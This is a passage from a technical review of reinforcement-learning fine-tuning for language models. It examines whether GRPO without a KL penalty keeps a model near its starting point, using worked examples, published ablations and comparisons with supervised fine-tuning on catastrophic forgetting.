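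Aiming at q₀ throughout amounts to supervised fine-tuning on a large, fixed set of the starting model's own correct responses. In this example, training on this fixed set leads to the nearest successful policy, while continually resampling from the current model leads away from it. This is hard to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation that sampling from the current model at each step keeps it close to π₀.

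Allowing inexact projections doesn't fix the theorem, because requiring the errors to have a finite sum is too weak a condition. Suppose the first projection produces (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), an error of 0.19 nats, and every later projection is exact. The second projection then gives (0.56, 0.44, 0), and the process stays there. The total error is finite, but the endpoint is 0.31 nats from π₀, while the nearest successful policy is 0.22 nats away. Later projections start from the current policy and don't use π₀, so they can't correct an early error.

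The softmax in this example is an exponential family, so the caveat about neural networks doesn't cover either problem. In the standard convergence theory for policy gradients, the theorem in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees that softmax policy gradient reaches the best possible expected reward if the learning rate is small enough. Both (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (1, 0, 0) have that reward, so the theorem doesn't determine which policy training reaches.

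### Natural gradients and rescaled advantages

Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much the scores change, while natural gradient ascent measures it by how much the output distribution changes. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information F. For softmax scores, the ordinary gradient is F times the vector of rewards, so the natural gradient is the vector of rewards, apart from a constant added to every score, which does not change the softmax output.

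The scores of A and B therefore rise at the same rate under natural gradient ascent. Their 75 to 25 split never changes, and the policy approaches (0.75, 0.25, 0). At every success rate along the way, the policy has the least possible KL(π‖π₀), as in the last column of the table. The probability of each answer changes at the rate πᵢ(rᵢ − p). This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which types that do better than average grow in proportion to their current share.

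The difference comes from how often the model samples each answer. The ordinary update for separate scores pushes A up three times as often as B because the model samples A three times as often. The natural gradient compensates for this frequency. In the matrix form, the probabilities change at a rate proportional to F·r under the natural gradient and F²·r under the ordinary gradient. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) derives the same squared matrix for the expected update of a softmax policy.

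Solving a KL-regularised step exactly, as in the off-policy derivation of GRPO's update, would have the same effect as the natural gradient. The exact solution reweights the current model's responses according to their reward, so correct responses keep the same probabilities relative to each other through any number of rounds. Taking one ordinary gradient step towards that solution does not preserve these relative probabilities.

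GRPO uses advantages where the theorem uses raw rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this substitution reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient direction unchanged. That is true of subtracting the baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the expected gradient, but on a single question it changes only the gradient's size. The model then moves along the same path at a different speed, so GRPO without length division also approaches (1, 0, 0), with or without dividing by the standard deviation.

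When several questions share parameters, the division can also change the direction, because it reweights the questions. This matters little for the language-model experiments in *RL's Razor*, because they used the Dr. GRPO loss, which omits the division.

### Exact projections with a limited model

The theorem can also fail when every projection is exact. Suppose a model takes a shortcut with probability 0.3 and, independently, checks its result with probability 0.5. It fails only when it takes the shortcut without checking, so it succeeds 85% of the time. Training can adjust the two probabilities but can't make one choice depend on the other. Such policies form an exponential family.

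As before, the nearest successful policy in this family never takes the shortcut and checks half the time. It is 0.36 nats from π₀. An exact projection first removes the failures, then finds the independent choices that best fit what is left by matching the frequency of each choice. This raises the probability of checking from 0.5 to 0.5/0.85 ≈ 0.59 and the probability of avoiding the shortcut from 0.7 to 0.7/0.85 ≈ 0.82.

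Every round divides both probabilities by the current success rate, so their ratio stays at 1.4. The process ends when the model never takes the shortcut and checks 5/7 of the time, which puts it 0.45 nats from π₀. While the model still takes shortcuts, it learns to check more often in general, and once the shortcuts are gone, checking less would not increase its reward.

The theorem would hold if the family could represent π₀ with its wrong responses removed, because the first exact projection would then produce that policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that language models often can't represent this policy, which he calls the filtered model. To do so, a model needs the right probabilities at every point where correct responses branch, whereas it can give a single correct response almost every time by memorising that response's tokens.

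He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols that count as correct if the last symbol matches the first. The starting model succeeds about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't represent the filtered model. One round of exact projection would produce its best fit to the filtered model, which succeeds only 39% of the time. Dymetman instead maximised reward with a penalty on KL(π‖π₀), using exact gradients. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat one symbol had 97% of the probability between them, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence had 97%.

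Dymetman also tried a richer policy class that does contain the filtered model. Gradient ascent from the starting model still collapsed when β was small, even though the gradients were exact and the optimum of the objective is then close to the filtered model. This resembles the three-answer example, since training ended away from the nearest policy even though that policy was available. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the steep gradient of the success rate early in training.

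### Competition among correct responses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the same competition for any number of answers. They group responses into "reasoning modes", such as different ways of solving a problem, and give each mode its own softmax score. Let yᵢ be mode i's share of the correct probability. Under the average GRPO update, the shares change at the rate

yᵢ · (yᵢ − sum over j of yⱼ²)

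times a positive factor that depends on p. A mode gains share if yᵢ exceeds the sum of squares. In the three-answer example, that sum is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so A gains and B loses. Rad and colleagues prove that the correct mode with the highest initial probability ends with all of it, unless there is a tie. Among wrong modes the effect reverses, and their shares become more equal as their total probability falls.

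They also consider a checker that makes mistakes. If it accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones, and its error rates are the same for every mode, the mistakes change only the speed of training, so even a perfect checker would not prevent the loss of correct modes.

Two labels in *Rate or Fate?* could mislead readers. Rad and colleagues call the GRPO update a natural gradient flow, but their equation contains the squared matrix, so it describes ordinary gradient ascent on the scores. They also contrast this update with "GRPO with KL regularization", which has the single matrix and would preserve the split between correct modes. Its KL term measures distance from the current policy at each step, whereas GRPO's usual penalty measures distance from a fixed reference model.

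*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) concludes, contrary to Rad and colleagues, that GRPO preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses. In its equation for two responses A and B, the growth rate of ln(π_A/π_B) equals the difference between their advantages, which is zero if both are correct. This is the replicator equation, so the result holds for natural gradients. Ordinary gradient ascent would multiply each advantage by that response's probability, which probably explains the disagreement.

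The same paper concludes that STaR, which trains a model on its own correct responses, collapses onto one of them. This contrast with GRPO is hard to explain from the two methods' objectives. On a single question with fresh samples, training on correct responses follows ∇p/p and GRPO follows another positive multiple of ∇p, so both should take the model along the same path.

Other theoretical work mostly agrees with Rad and colleagues. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar feedback for competing strategies under GRPO, DAPO and the related method GSPO. Probability shifts quickly between strategies but slowly among the responses within each one. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) models reasoning as a Markov chain and proves that REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty favour chains that are easy for the base model. The proof assumes exact expected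 gradients, so sampling noise can't be the cause of this preference.

Yao and colleagues are more optimistic about long training. They describe an early stage in which the model concentrates on responses that are already likely, then a later one in which a better but less likely response catches up. This requires the less likely response to have a higher advantage than the dominant one. With a 0/1 checker, two correct responses have the same reward, so the average update never helps the less likely one catch up.

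Finite groups add chance to this competition. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, show that when each response has its own score, a response that doesn't appear in the group gets no update, because the advantages in the group sum to zero. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a small GRPO experiment with three correct tokens. The tokens started with nearly equal probabilities, but unequal counts in the samples gave one a lead, which the updates amplified. The total probability of a correct token stayed high, but by step 299 almost all of it had moved to one token.

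Natural gradients would keep the split between correct responses constant on average, but they would not remove this randomness. Each finite sample still shifts the split slightly, and nothing restores the original split. Over a long enough run, a correct response can become so rare that the model stops sampling it.

### From separate scores to shared weights

A language model scores individual tokens, not whole responses. If each prefix had its own independent set of token scores, the gradient for a token's score would be the probability of reaching the prefix, times the token's probability there, times the difference between the success rate after choosing that token and the average success rate from that prefix. If two tokens led to correct answers equally often, the more likely one would again gain faster. This competition between tokens would be slower at prefixes the model rarely reaches.

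Real models use the same weights for all prefixes, so an update based on one response also changes the probabilities of others. Yu and colleagues show that a response outside the group can gain or lose probability, depending on how well its gradient aligns with those of the sampled responses. If two correct solutions rely on much the same weights, reinforcing the common one may also make the rare one more likely. The three-answer example disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how quickly a language model would lose its rarer solutions, or whether it would lose them at all.

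The optimiser also affects where training ends. AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, so its update differs from an ordinary gradient step. It also differs from a natural gradient step, which also accounts for how weights jointly affect the outputs.

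## Training runs with and without the KL penalty

We can't determine from theory how much a real run gains or loses without the KL penalty. The direct test is to train the same model several times, changing only β. Most such published tests are small parts of papers on other topics, and they usually report scores and stability without measuring how far the model moved.

### Mathematics

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a modified form of GRPO on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They made 20 passes through the problems, or roughly 145 rounds of sampling with four gradient steps each. They varied β with everything else fixed, and separately trained a GRPO baseline. In the table, pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sampled response, and pass@256 is the share of questions on which at least one of 256 responses is correct.

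| Method | β | MATH pass@1 | Olympiad pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@1 | MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGPO | 0 | 77.2 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 96.6 |
| AGPO | 0.0005 | 76.8 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 96.0 |
| AGPO | 0.001 | 76.3 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 0.005 | 76.2 | 37.5 | 28.4 | 94.7 |

Removing the penalty raised AGPO's pass@1 by 0.9 to 1.6 points compared with β = 0.001, on these benchmarks and two others. With β = 0.001, AGPO is within 0.1 points of GRPO on all three pass@1 scores in the table, so its pass@1 advantage in the paper's main comparison may come largely from dropping the penalty. AGPO still outperforms GRPO at pass@256 with β = 0.001.

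The effect of β on AGPO may not carry over to GRPO. AGPO uses rewards of +1 and −1, divides by √(σ² + 4) instead of the standard deviation σ, and subtracts another 1 from the advantage of every wrong response. In a large group, and ignoring division by length, its average update is

∇p · (1 + 1/√(1 + p(1 − p)))

The factor in brackets stays between 1.89 and 2, so AGPO comes close to maximising the success probability p, as plain REINFORCE does.

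But methods whose average updates point in the same direction can behave very differently. Xu and colleagues also trained the model with REINFORCE and with W-REINFORCE, which gives correct responses a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. Their average updates are 2∇p and 1.1∇p. REINFORCE's outputs lost nearly all their variety, and its pass@256 on MATH fell to 92.3. W-REINFORCE's outputs stayed more varied than the base model's, and its pass@256 was 96.6. The difference must come from something the average leaves out, such as sampling noise or the later steps on each batch. Xu and colleagues attribute AGPO's tolerance of β = 0 to its emphasis on wrong responses, an emphasis GRPO lacks.

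They also report that performance declined noticeably at β = 0 when training continued for hundreds of gradient steps. They still recommend β = 0, but the best value may depend on when training stops.

*iGRPO* (2026), which trains a model to improve on the best of its own drafts, found that scores differed only slightly across several values of β. The best overall score, 70.23%, came at β = 0.0001, but the main experiments used β = 0 to reduce overhead.

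With only one run per value of β, differences of about a point are hard to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) kept β at 0.001 and trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. They tried three rewards with three random seeds each. With the reward fixed, changing the seed moved the average score by 3.0 to 5.2 points, even though the test suite had more than 51,000 questions. The stopping point also mattered, as the best score in one run was 24.9% up to step 180 and 31.8% by step 310. The spread between seeds may be smaller for a larger model on mathematics.

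### Visual tasks

Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in *GuirlVG*, where they trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text, to locate buttons and other elements in screenshots. They used low-rank adapters and compared accuracy on the ScreenSpot benchmark after 500 steps. They also tried multiplying the penalty on each response by its reward divided by the maximum reward, so that high-scoring responses get the strongest penalty.

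| β | Penalty scaled by reward | ScreenSpot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | no | 83.4% |
| 0 | no | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | no | 85.6% |
| 0.0001 | yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | yes | 77.5% |

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the run with β = 0 scored 7.2 points higher than the run with β = 0.000001. A penalty that small is practically no penalty, so the gap is probably due to training noise. If so, the differences of one or two points among the other rows could also be noise. Accuracy also fell from 87.4% to 83.9% when they increased the group size from six to eight, which is unexpected because larger groups give better baselines. Kang and colleagues instead conclude that GRPO is sensitive to the strength of the penalty and that too small a β harms performance.

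In *Where to Look* (2026), a weaker KL penalty gave worse results. The model had to move through a scene until its view matched a target, and after supervised fine-tuning it succeeded 24.8% of the time. Further training with single-turn GRPO lowered this to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and 9.4% at β = 0.01, and the model also became worse at judging when to stop. Since GRPO did harm at both settings, the stronger penalty probably helped by preserving more of what the model could already do. The experiment doesn't show that a penalty helps when training is improving the model.

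*KVPO* (2026) reports the opposite of the usual result in mathematics. It trains a video generator on rewards for qualities such as visual appeal, which no simple checker can verify. At β = 0, all scores fell well below those of the untrained model, and the best balance came at β between 3 and 5. This fits the original argument for the penalty, which was about rewards that are only a proxy for what people want. These large values of β can't be compared directly with those used in mathematics, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the program measures divergence.

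### Sparse rewards and reused samples

The clearest collapse without a penalty comes from small models trained from scratch. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, gave two-layer transformers a sequence of binary tokens to reproduce in reverse. The reward was 1 if the whole output was right and 0 otherwise. GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt and made four passes over each batch. The table gives the average share of sequences with any mistake over 20 seeds:

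| Sequence length | Error at β = 0.04 | Error at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | above 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | above 95% |

These gaps are far too large to be noise, but the penalty here measures distance from the model that sampled the current batch, not from the starting model, which was random and had no abilities worth preserving. The experiment therefore shows that limiting movement within each round can stabilise training. It is not evidence about whether a pretrained model should stay near its starting point.

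At the first gradient step after sampling, the current model and the sampling model are identical, so the penalty's gradient is zero. The penalty takes effect only on later steps that reuse the same batch. On those steps, groups whose responses all receive the same reward have zero advantages, so they contribute only the KL term, which pulls the current model back towards the sampling model. In a separate experiment with 32 responses per group, Kaddour removed such groups from the loss, and the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

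The same set-up gave an error of 4.3% with one pass over each batch. If a pass is a single gradient step, the penalty had no effect in that run, which suggests that GRPO can learn from this sparse reward without a penalty when it doesn't reuse samples. The larger groups may also have helped, because they more often contain a correct response. With more passes, the error rose and then fell, to 37.6% with two, 3.3% with eight and 1.1% with sixteen.

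Language-model runs have shown similar instability. Rottman and colleagues' full fine-tuning run collapsed without a penalty, and Shah and colleagues stabilised asynchronous training with a small KL penalty (β = 0.005). Kang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning tended to be unstable unless they used a much lower learning rate than for adapters. When they reduced it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy, almost the same as with adapters. A penalty that is necessary at one learning rate may therefore be unnecessary at another.

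### Why β does not measure distance

An ablation over β can show how the penalty affects scores and stability under particular settings, but not how far the model moved unless the researchers measured that separately, because β only sets how heavily divergence is penalised. A short run at β = 0 with a low learning rate may end closer to the starting model than a long run with a penalty, and two runs with equal scores may end at different distances from it.

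Lambert shows the KL to the starting model for one GRPO run, which trained the OLMo-2-7B base model with β = 0. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed, while the KL rose and then fluctuated without a steady trend. He describes this as a healthy curve. In the DAPO run that Zhu and colleagues plotted, by contrast, the KL kept rising.

A model can still be changing when its KL curve is flat. Suppose a model starts by giving two correct answers equally often, then shifts to giving one of them 90% of the time. Its KL(π‖π₀) on that question is then 0.37 nats. If it later switches to giving the other answer 90% of the time, the KL is again 0.37 nats. Lambert shows no matched run with a penalty, so we can't tell from his curve how much the penalty would have reduced the distance.

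An older technique makes it possible to compare runs at similar distances. According to Lambert, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL and adjusted β during training:

β_next = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Here e is the measured KL minus the target, divided by the target and limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. β rises when the measured KL is above the target and falls when it is below. Each adjustment changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least about 35 adjustments. Runs with different seeds then end at about the same KL, so researchers can compare their scores at a similar distance from the starting model. Most current programs instead use a small constant β or no KL penalty.

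A KL penalty may improve a model because the model moves less from its starting point, or because it moves in a better direction. An ordinary ablation mixes these effects, and comparing runs at equal KL would help separate them. If two runs have the same KL, measured in the same way, but different scores, the amount of movement can't explain the difference.

### Two conflicting reasons for β = 0

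Developers who drop the penalty often do so to let the model change more. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models removed it to improve learning. The GLM-5 team, he says, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's training recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* argue that a penalty hinders exploration, which also assumes that it limits how much the model changes.

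The other defence of β = 0 is that on-policy training keeps the model close to its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert also accepts a version of this, writing that on-policy reinforcement learning has implicit regularisation. The two defences conflict. If the model would stay close without a penalty, the penalty should restrain little, and removing it should bring little benefit. Much faster learning after its removal would mean that the penalty must have been blocking changes that training would otherwise have made.

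Both claims can be true in a weaker sense. A model trained with β = 0 might move further than one trained with a penalty, but less far than one given supervised fine-tuning on somebody else's answers. "Close" then means only closer than after supervised fine-tuning. The distance may still be large, and behaviours the reward doesn't test may have been lost. If a developer drops the penalty to let the model move further, the lack of a penalty isn't evidence that the model stayed close to its starting point.

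Dropping the KL penalty also saves memory and computation, because the program no longer has to store a fixed reference model and run it over every sampled response. That is true however far the model moves from its starting point. Another argument for dropping the penalty is that a checker removes the danger of over-optimising a learned reward. This argument concerns the reliability of the reward, so it is also compatible with the model moving far or staying close.

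TMax is a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. According to Lambert, one of its developers, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0 for the final recipe.

Some GRPO runs still use the KL penalty. DeepSeek used β = 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and later corrected the penalty's estimator in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Jayadas and colleagues kept β = 0.001 in an otherwise fairly plain GRPO recipe, but they didn't vary β, so their results don't show whether the runs needed a penalty.

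### Long runs and reference resets

In long runs with a fixed reference, the KL penalty pulls the model back more strongly as it learns, and this pull can eventually balance the push from the reward. Lowering β weakens the pull. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model resets the measured divergence to zero and lets the model move again.

ProRL, a 2025 project that studied unusually long reinforcement learning runs, kept a KL penalty and reset the reference model to the current model during training, as the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also does. A reset would change almost nothing if the two models were still nearly identical. ProRL's use of resets therefore suggests that, even with a penalty, the model can diverge from the reference enough to hinder further training.

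The exact solution for a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) shows how resets weaken the limit. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy has e^(1/β) times the reference model's odds of success. If training reaches this optimum before each reset, the odds grow by the same factor every time. Take β = 1 and a starting success probability of 0.2:

| Training periods completed, with a reset between them | Success probability |
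|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.83 |

If each period of training reaches its optimum and the reference model is then reset to the current policy, the policy after n periods is the same as the optimum under a single penalty of β/n measured from the original model. Three periods at β = 1 therefore allow as much movement as one at β = 1/3. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, but each reset still lets the model move further from the original.

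Resets also make accidental changes permanent. Suppose the original model used two correct methods equally often, and training has shifted the split to 80 to 20 by the time of a reset. The penalty had been pulling the model back towards equal use, but after the reset it pulls towards 80 to 20, because the loss no longer depends on the original split. The same applies to changes in abilities that the reward doesn't test.

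When a run resets its reference model, the KL to the latest reference falls to zero at each reset, even though the model hasn't moved back towards its starting point. Adding up the KL from each period doesn't give the total either. Suppose a behaviour's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.03 before a reset and from 0.03 to 0.5 after it. The smallest KL divergences consistent with these two changes are 0.07 and 1.08 nats, which sum to 1.15, but the smallest divergence from the original model is 2.76 nats. To know how far a long run has moved the model, its developers have to keep the original model and measure KL against it throughout.

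### Distance from the sampling policy

More recent recipes use regularisation again, but for a different purpose. Lambert attributes the change to the spread of tool use. An agent may take more than twenty turns to finish a task, and to save time the training system may use responses that an older version of the model began and a newer one finished. The sampling and training programs can also assign different probabilities to the same token. In such systems, he argues, distance from the policy that generated the samples causes failures before distance from the starting model does. In the TMax experiments, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five.

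With this software mismatch, the true ratio for a token has two parts:

π_new/π_sampler = (π_new/π_old) × (π_old/π_sampler)

π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the training program computes for the current model and for the model at the time of sampling. π_sampler is the probability that the sampling program used. The first factor measures how much training has changed the model's probabilities since sampling, and the second measures the mismatch between the two programs. If a GRPO program recomputes the old probabilities with its training software, its ratio contains only the first factor. That ratio equals 1 at the first gradient step after sampling, so the data look on-policy even if the sampling program used different probabilities.

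Small errors add up over a long response. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities for each token differ by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 200 tokens, the log-ratio of the whole response has a standard deviation of 0.14. Over 10,000 tokens it is 1, so a typical response may be nearly three times as probable under one program as under the other. Errors biased in one direction would add up faster.

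Kaddour describes two responses to these problems. ScaleRL, a study of large-scale reinforcement learning, limits the size of the correction for stale samples so that a few tokens with extreme ratios can't dominate an update. It found that staleness affected how efficiently training used computing power, but not the performance it eventually approached. IcePop compares the two programs' probabilities for each token and discards the token's gradient if their ratio is outside a set range. The mismatch between the programs is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network.

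Other methods limit how far the model moves from the version that generated the samples. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes DPPO, which replaces the probability ratio with an estimate of how much the distribution has changed. Lambert explains that DPPO uses binary total variation, which treats the next token as either the sampled one or anything else. This equals the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. In the paper's example, the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as only 0.0099, while the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 counts as 0.19. A limit of 0.1 would therefore catch the fall, which ordinary clipping misses.

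None of these methods keeps the model near π₀. They limit its distance from the sampling policy, which resembles a KL penalty whose reference resets every round. If each round could raise the odds of some behaviour by only 1%, a thousand rounds in the same direction would multiply them by about 21,000. A behaviour that began with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would end at about 95%.

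## Experiments comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

Most of the evidence that on-policy training keeps a model near its starting point comes from comparisons with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model that learns a new task often gets worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, three groups reported that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they disagreed about why. Lambert presents two of these studies in his textbook as evidence of implicit regularisation.

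### Forgetting after learning a new task

For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator. The RL runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts, with responses from other models. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions, GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and the robot model RT-1 provided successful movements.

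A method can seem to forget less because it has learnt less. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings, and plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its performance on old ones. The old tasks were six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming for the language models, and opening and closing drawers for the robot. They compared only models close to the best trade-off that each method achieved.

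As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the old tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. The learning rates overlapped (1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for reinforcement learning and 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT), so smaller steps don't explain the difference.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026; first appeared October 2025) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. (This is not the Chen group that repeated the random-reward experiment.) They trained each model to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then tested it on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks. On Countdown, SFT raised the accuracy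 of Llama-3.1-8B by 25.5 points and lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points and the average on the other tasks by 0.5 points.

A model can score lower without losing the underlying ability. After SFT on Countdown, the same Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. The model may have begun to treat ordinary requests as arithmetic puzzles. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a suitable prompt recovered abilities that had seemed lost.

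Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven visual tasks, one after another. The table shows the model's average accuracy on those tasks after the last round of training, the average drop from its best accuracy on each task, and its scores on two general benchmarks when prompted to show its working.

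| Training | Seven tasks | Fall from best | MMMU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 52.1 | 47.5 |
| SFT | 54.0 | 10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | 2.1 | 53.7 | 45.1 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | 3.8 | 48.7 | 35.4 |

RLOO and ReMax are on-policy methods that differ from GRPO mainly in their baselines. The model trained with ReMax lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro, so sampling from the current model during training doesn't guarantee that it keeps its other abilities. However, it scored slightly above the untrained model when the prompt asked for a direct answer, so it may have become worse at writing out its working without losing knowledge.

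This comparison is less controlled than the one in *RL's Razor*. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, and ran each configuration once. The methods also didn't learn equally well. On questions about pathology images, SFT reached 62.2% and GRPO only 41.3%.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. Language-model runs took too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so they built a small task from images of handwritten digits. The network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the image. For a picture of a 6, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers. They first trained a small network on both this task and recognising clothes, then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much worse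 it became at recognising clothes.

They produced about 500 checkpoints per method and fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting against each candidate predictor. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
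| Squared-distance measure on outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Forgetting and divergence both grow during training, so almost any measure of change will correlate with forgetting to some degree. The gap between KL and the other measures is therefore more informative than the 0.96 alone. Points from reinforcement learning and from SFT with different labels fell on the same curve, which suggests that the training method affects forgetting mainly through how far it moves the model's outputs.

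KL(π₀‖π) best predicts forgetting, but the paper's theorem is about the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀). The two gave similar results on the digits but may not do so elsewhere. Even if training did minimise KL(π‖π₀), it might not minimise KL(π₀‖π).

In the language models, the fit to KL(π₀‖π) was looser, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation. Each cell below gives the average fall on other tasks in percentage points, followed by KL(π₀‖π) on the trained task. The SFT runs used responses from Llama-3.3-70B, and the self-SFT runs used correct responses written by the starting model.

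| Model and trained task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

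GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But of the two SFT variants, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. Over all 18 runs the correlation is 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Part of the scatter comes from pooling tasks whose KL values differ in scale. Still, GRPO moved Llama by 70.6 nats on Countdown without any forgetting, while self-SFT moved Qwen by 3.0 nats on MMLU and lowered its performance on other tasks by 14 points.

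On Countdown, GRPO moved the model much less than SFT did, but still a long way. Its divergence was 70.6 nats, about one-eighteenth of SFT's, but far more than the 6.9 nats needed to make a one-in-a-thousand behaviour certain. The model moved this far even though the GRPO run had a KL penalty, with β = 0.05.

A result from May 2026 also suggests that KL does not fully explain forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions from the science dataset that Shenfeld and colleagues used. Their reinforcement learning model forgot less than their SFT model, although its KL from the original model was larger. However, they measured KL on the old tasks and began reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so this is not a direct test of the relation in *RL's Razor*.

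They suggest that retention depends on preserving the model's internal circuits, meaning the attention heads that matter for its answers. About 68% of the heads in the original circuit were still part of the circuit after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning preserved the model's internals better. They compared representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs and measured how closely the similarities between them matched those in the original model, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56 at similar accuracy on the new task. Neither group intervened on the internals to test whether preserving them prevents forgetting.

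### On-policy samples or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT in at least two ways that could explain the gap. It trains on the current model's own responses, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | Samples from the current model | Fixed responses from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | SFT |
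| Correct and wrong responses | GRPO | SimPO |

REINFORCE, used here without negative examples, behaved much like GRPO in both forgetting and KL divergence. SimPO, which trains a model on fixed data to prefer a correct response to a wrong one by a set margin, behaved much like SFT on both. Negative examples therefore seem unnecessary for reducing forgetting, and adding them to fixed data doesn't reduce it.

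The two columns still differ in two ways, because the fixed responses were both old and written by other models. Self-SFT helps to separate these factors, since the model trained on responses from its own starting point and still forgot a lot. Chen and colleagues then tried iterative SFT, in which the current model writes new responses at the start of each pass through the data. This matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the trained task, with little or no forgetting. Avoiding forgetting therefore seems to require refreshing the responses during training, but not at every gradient step.

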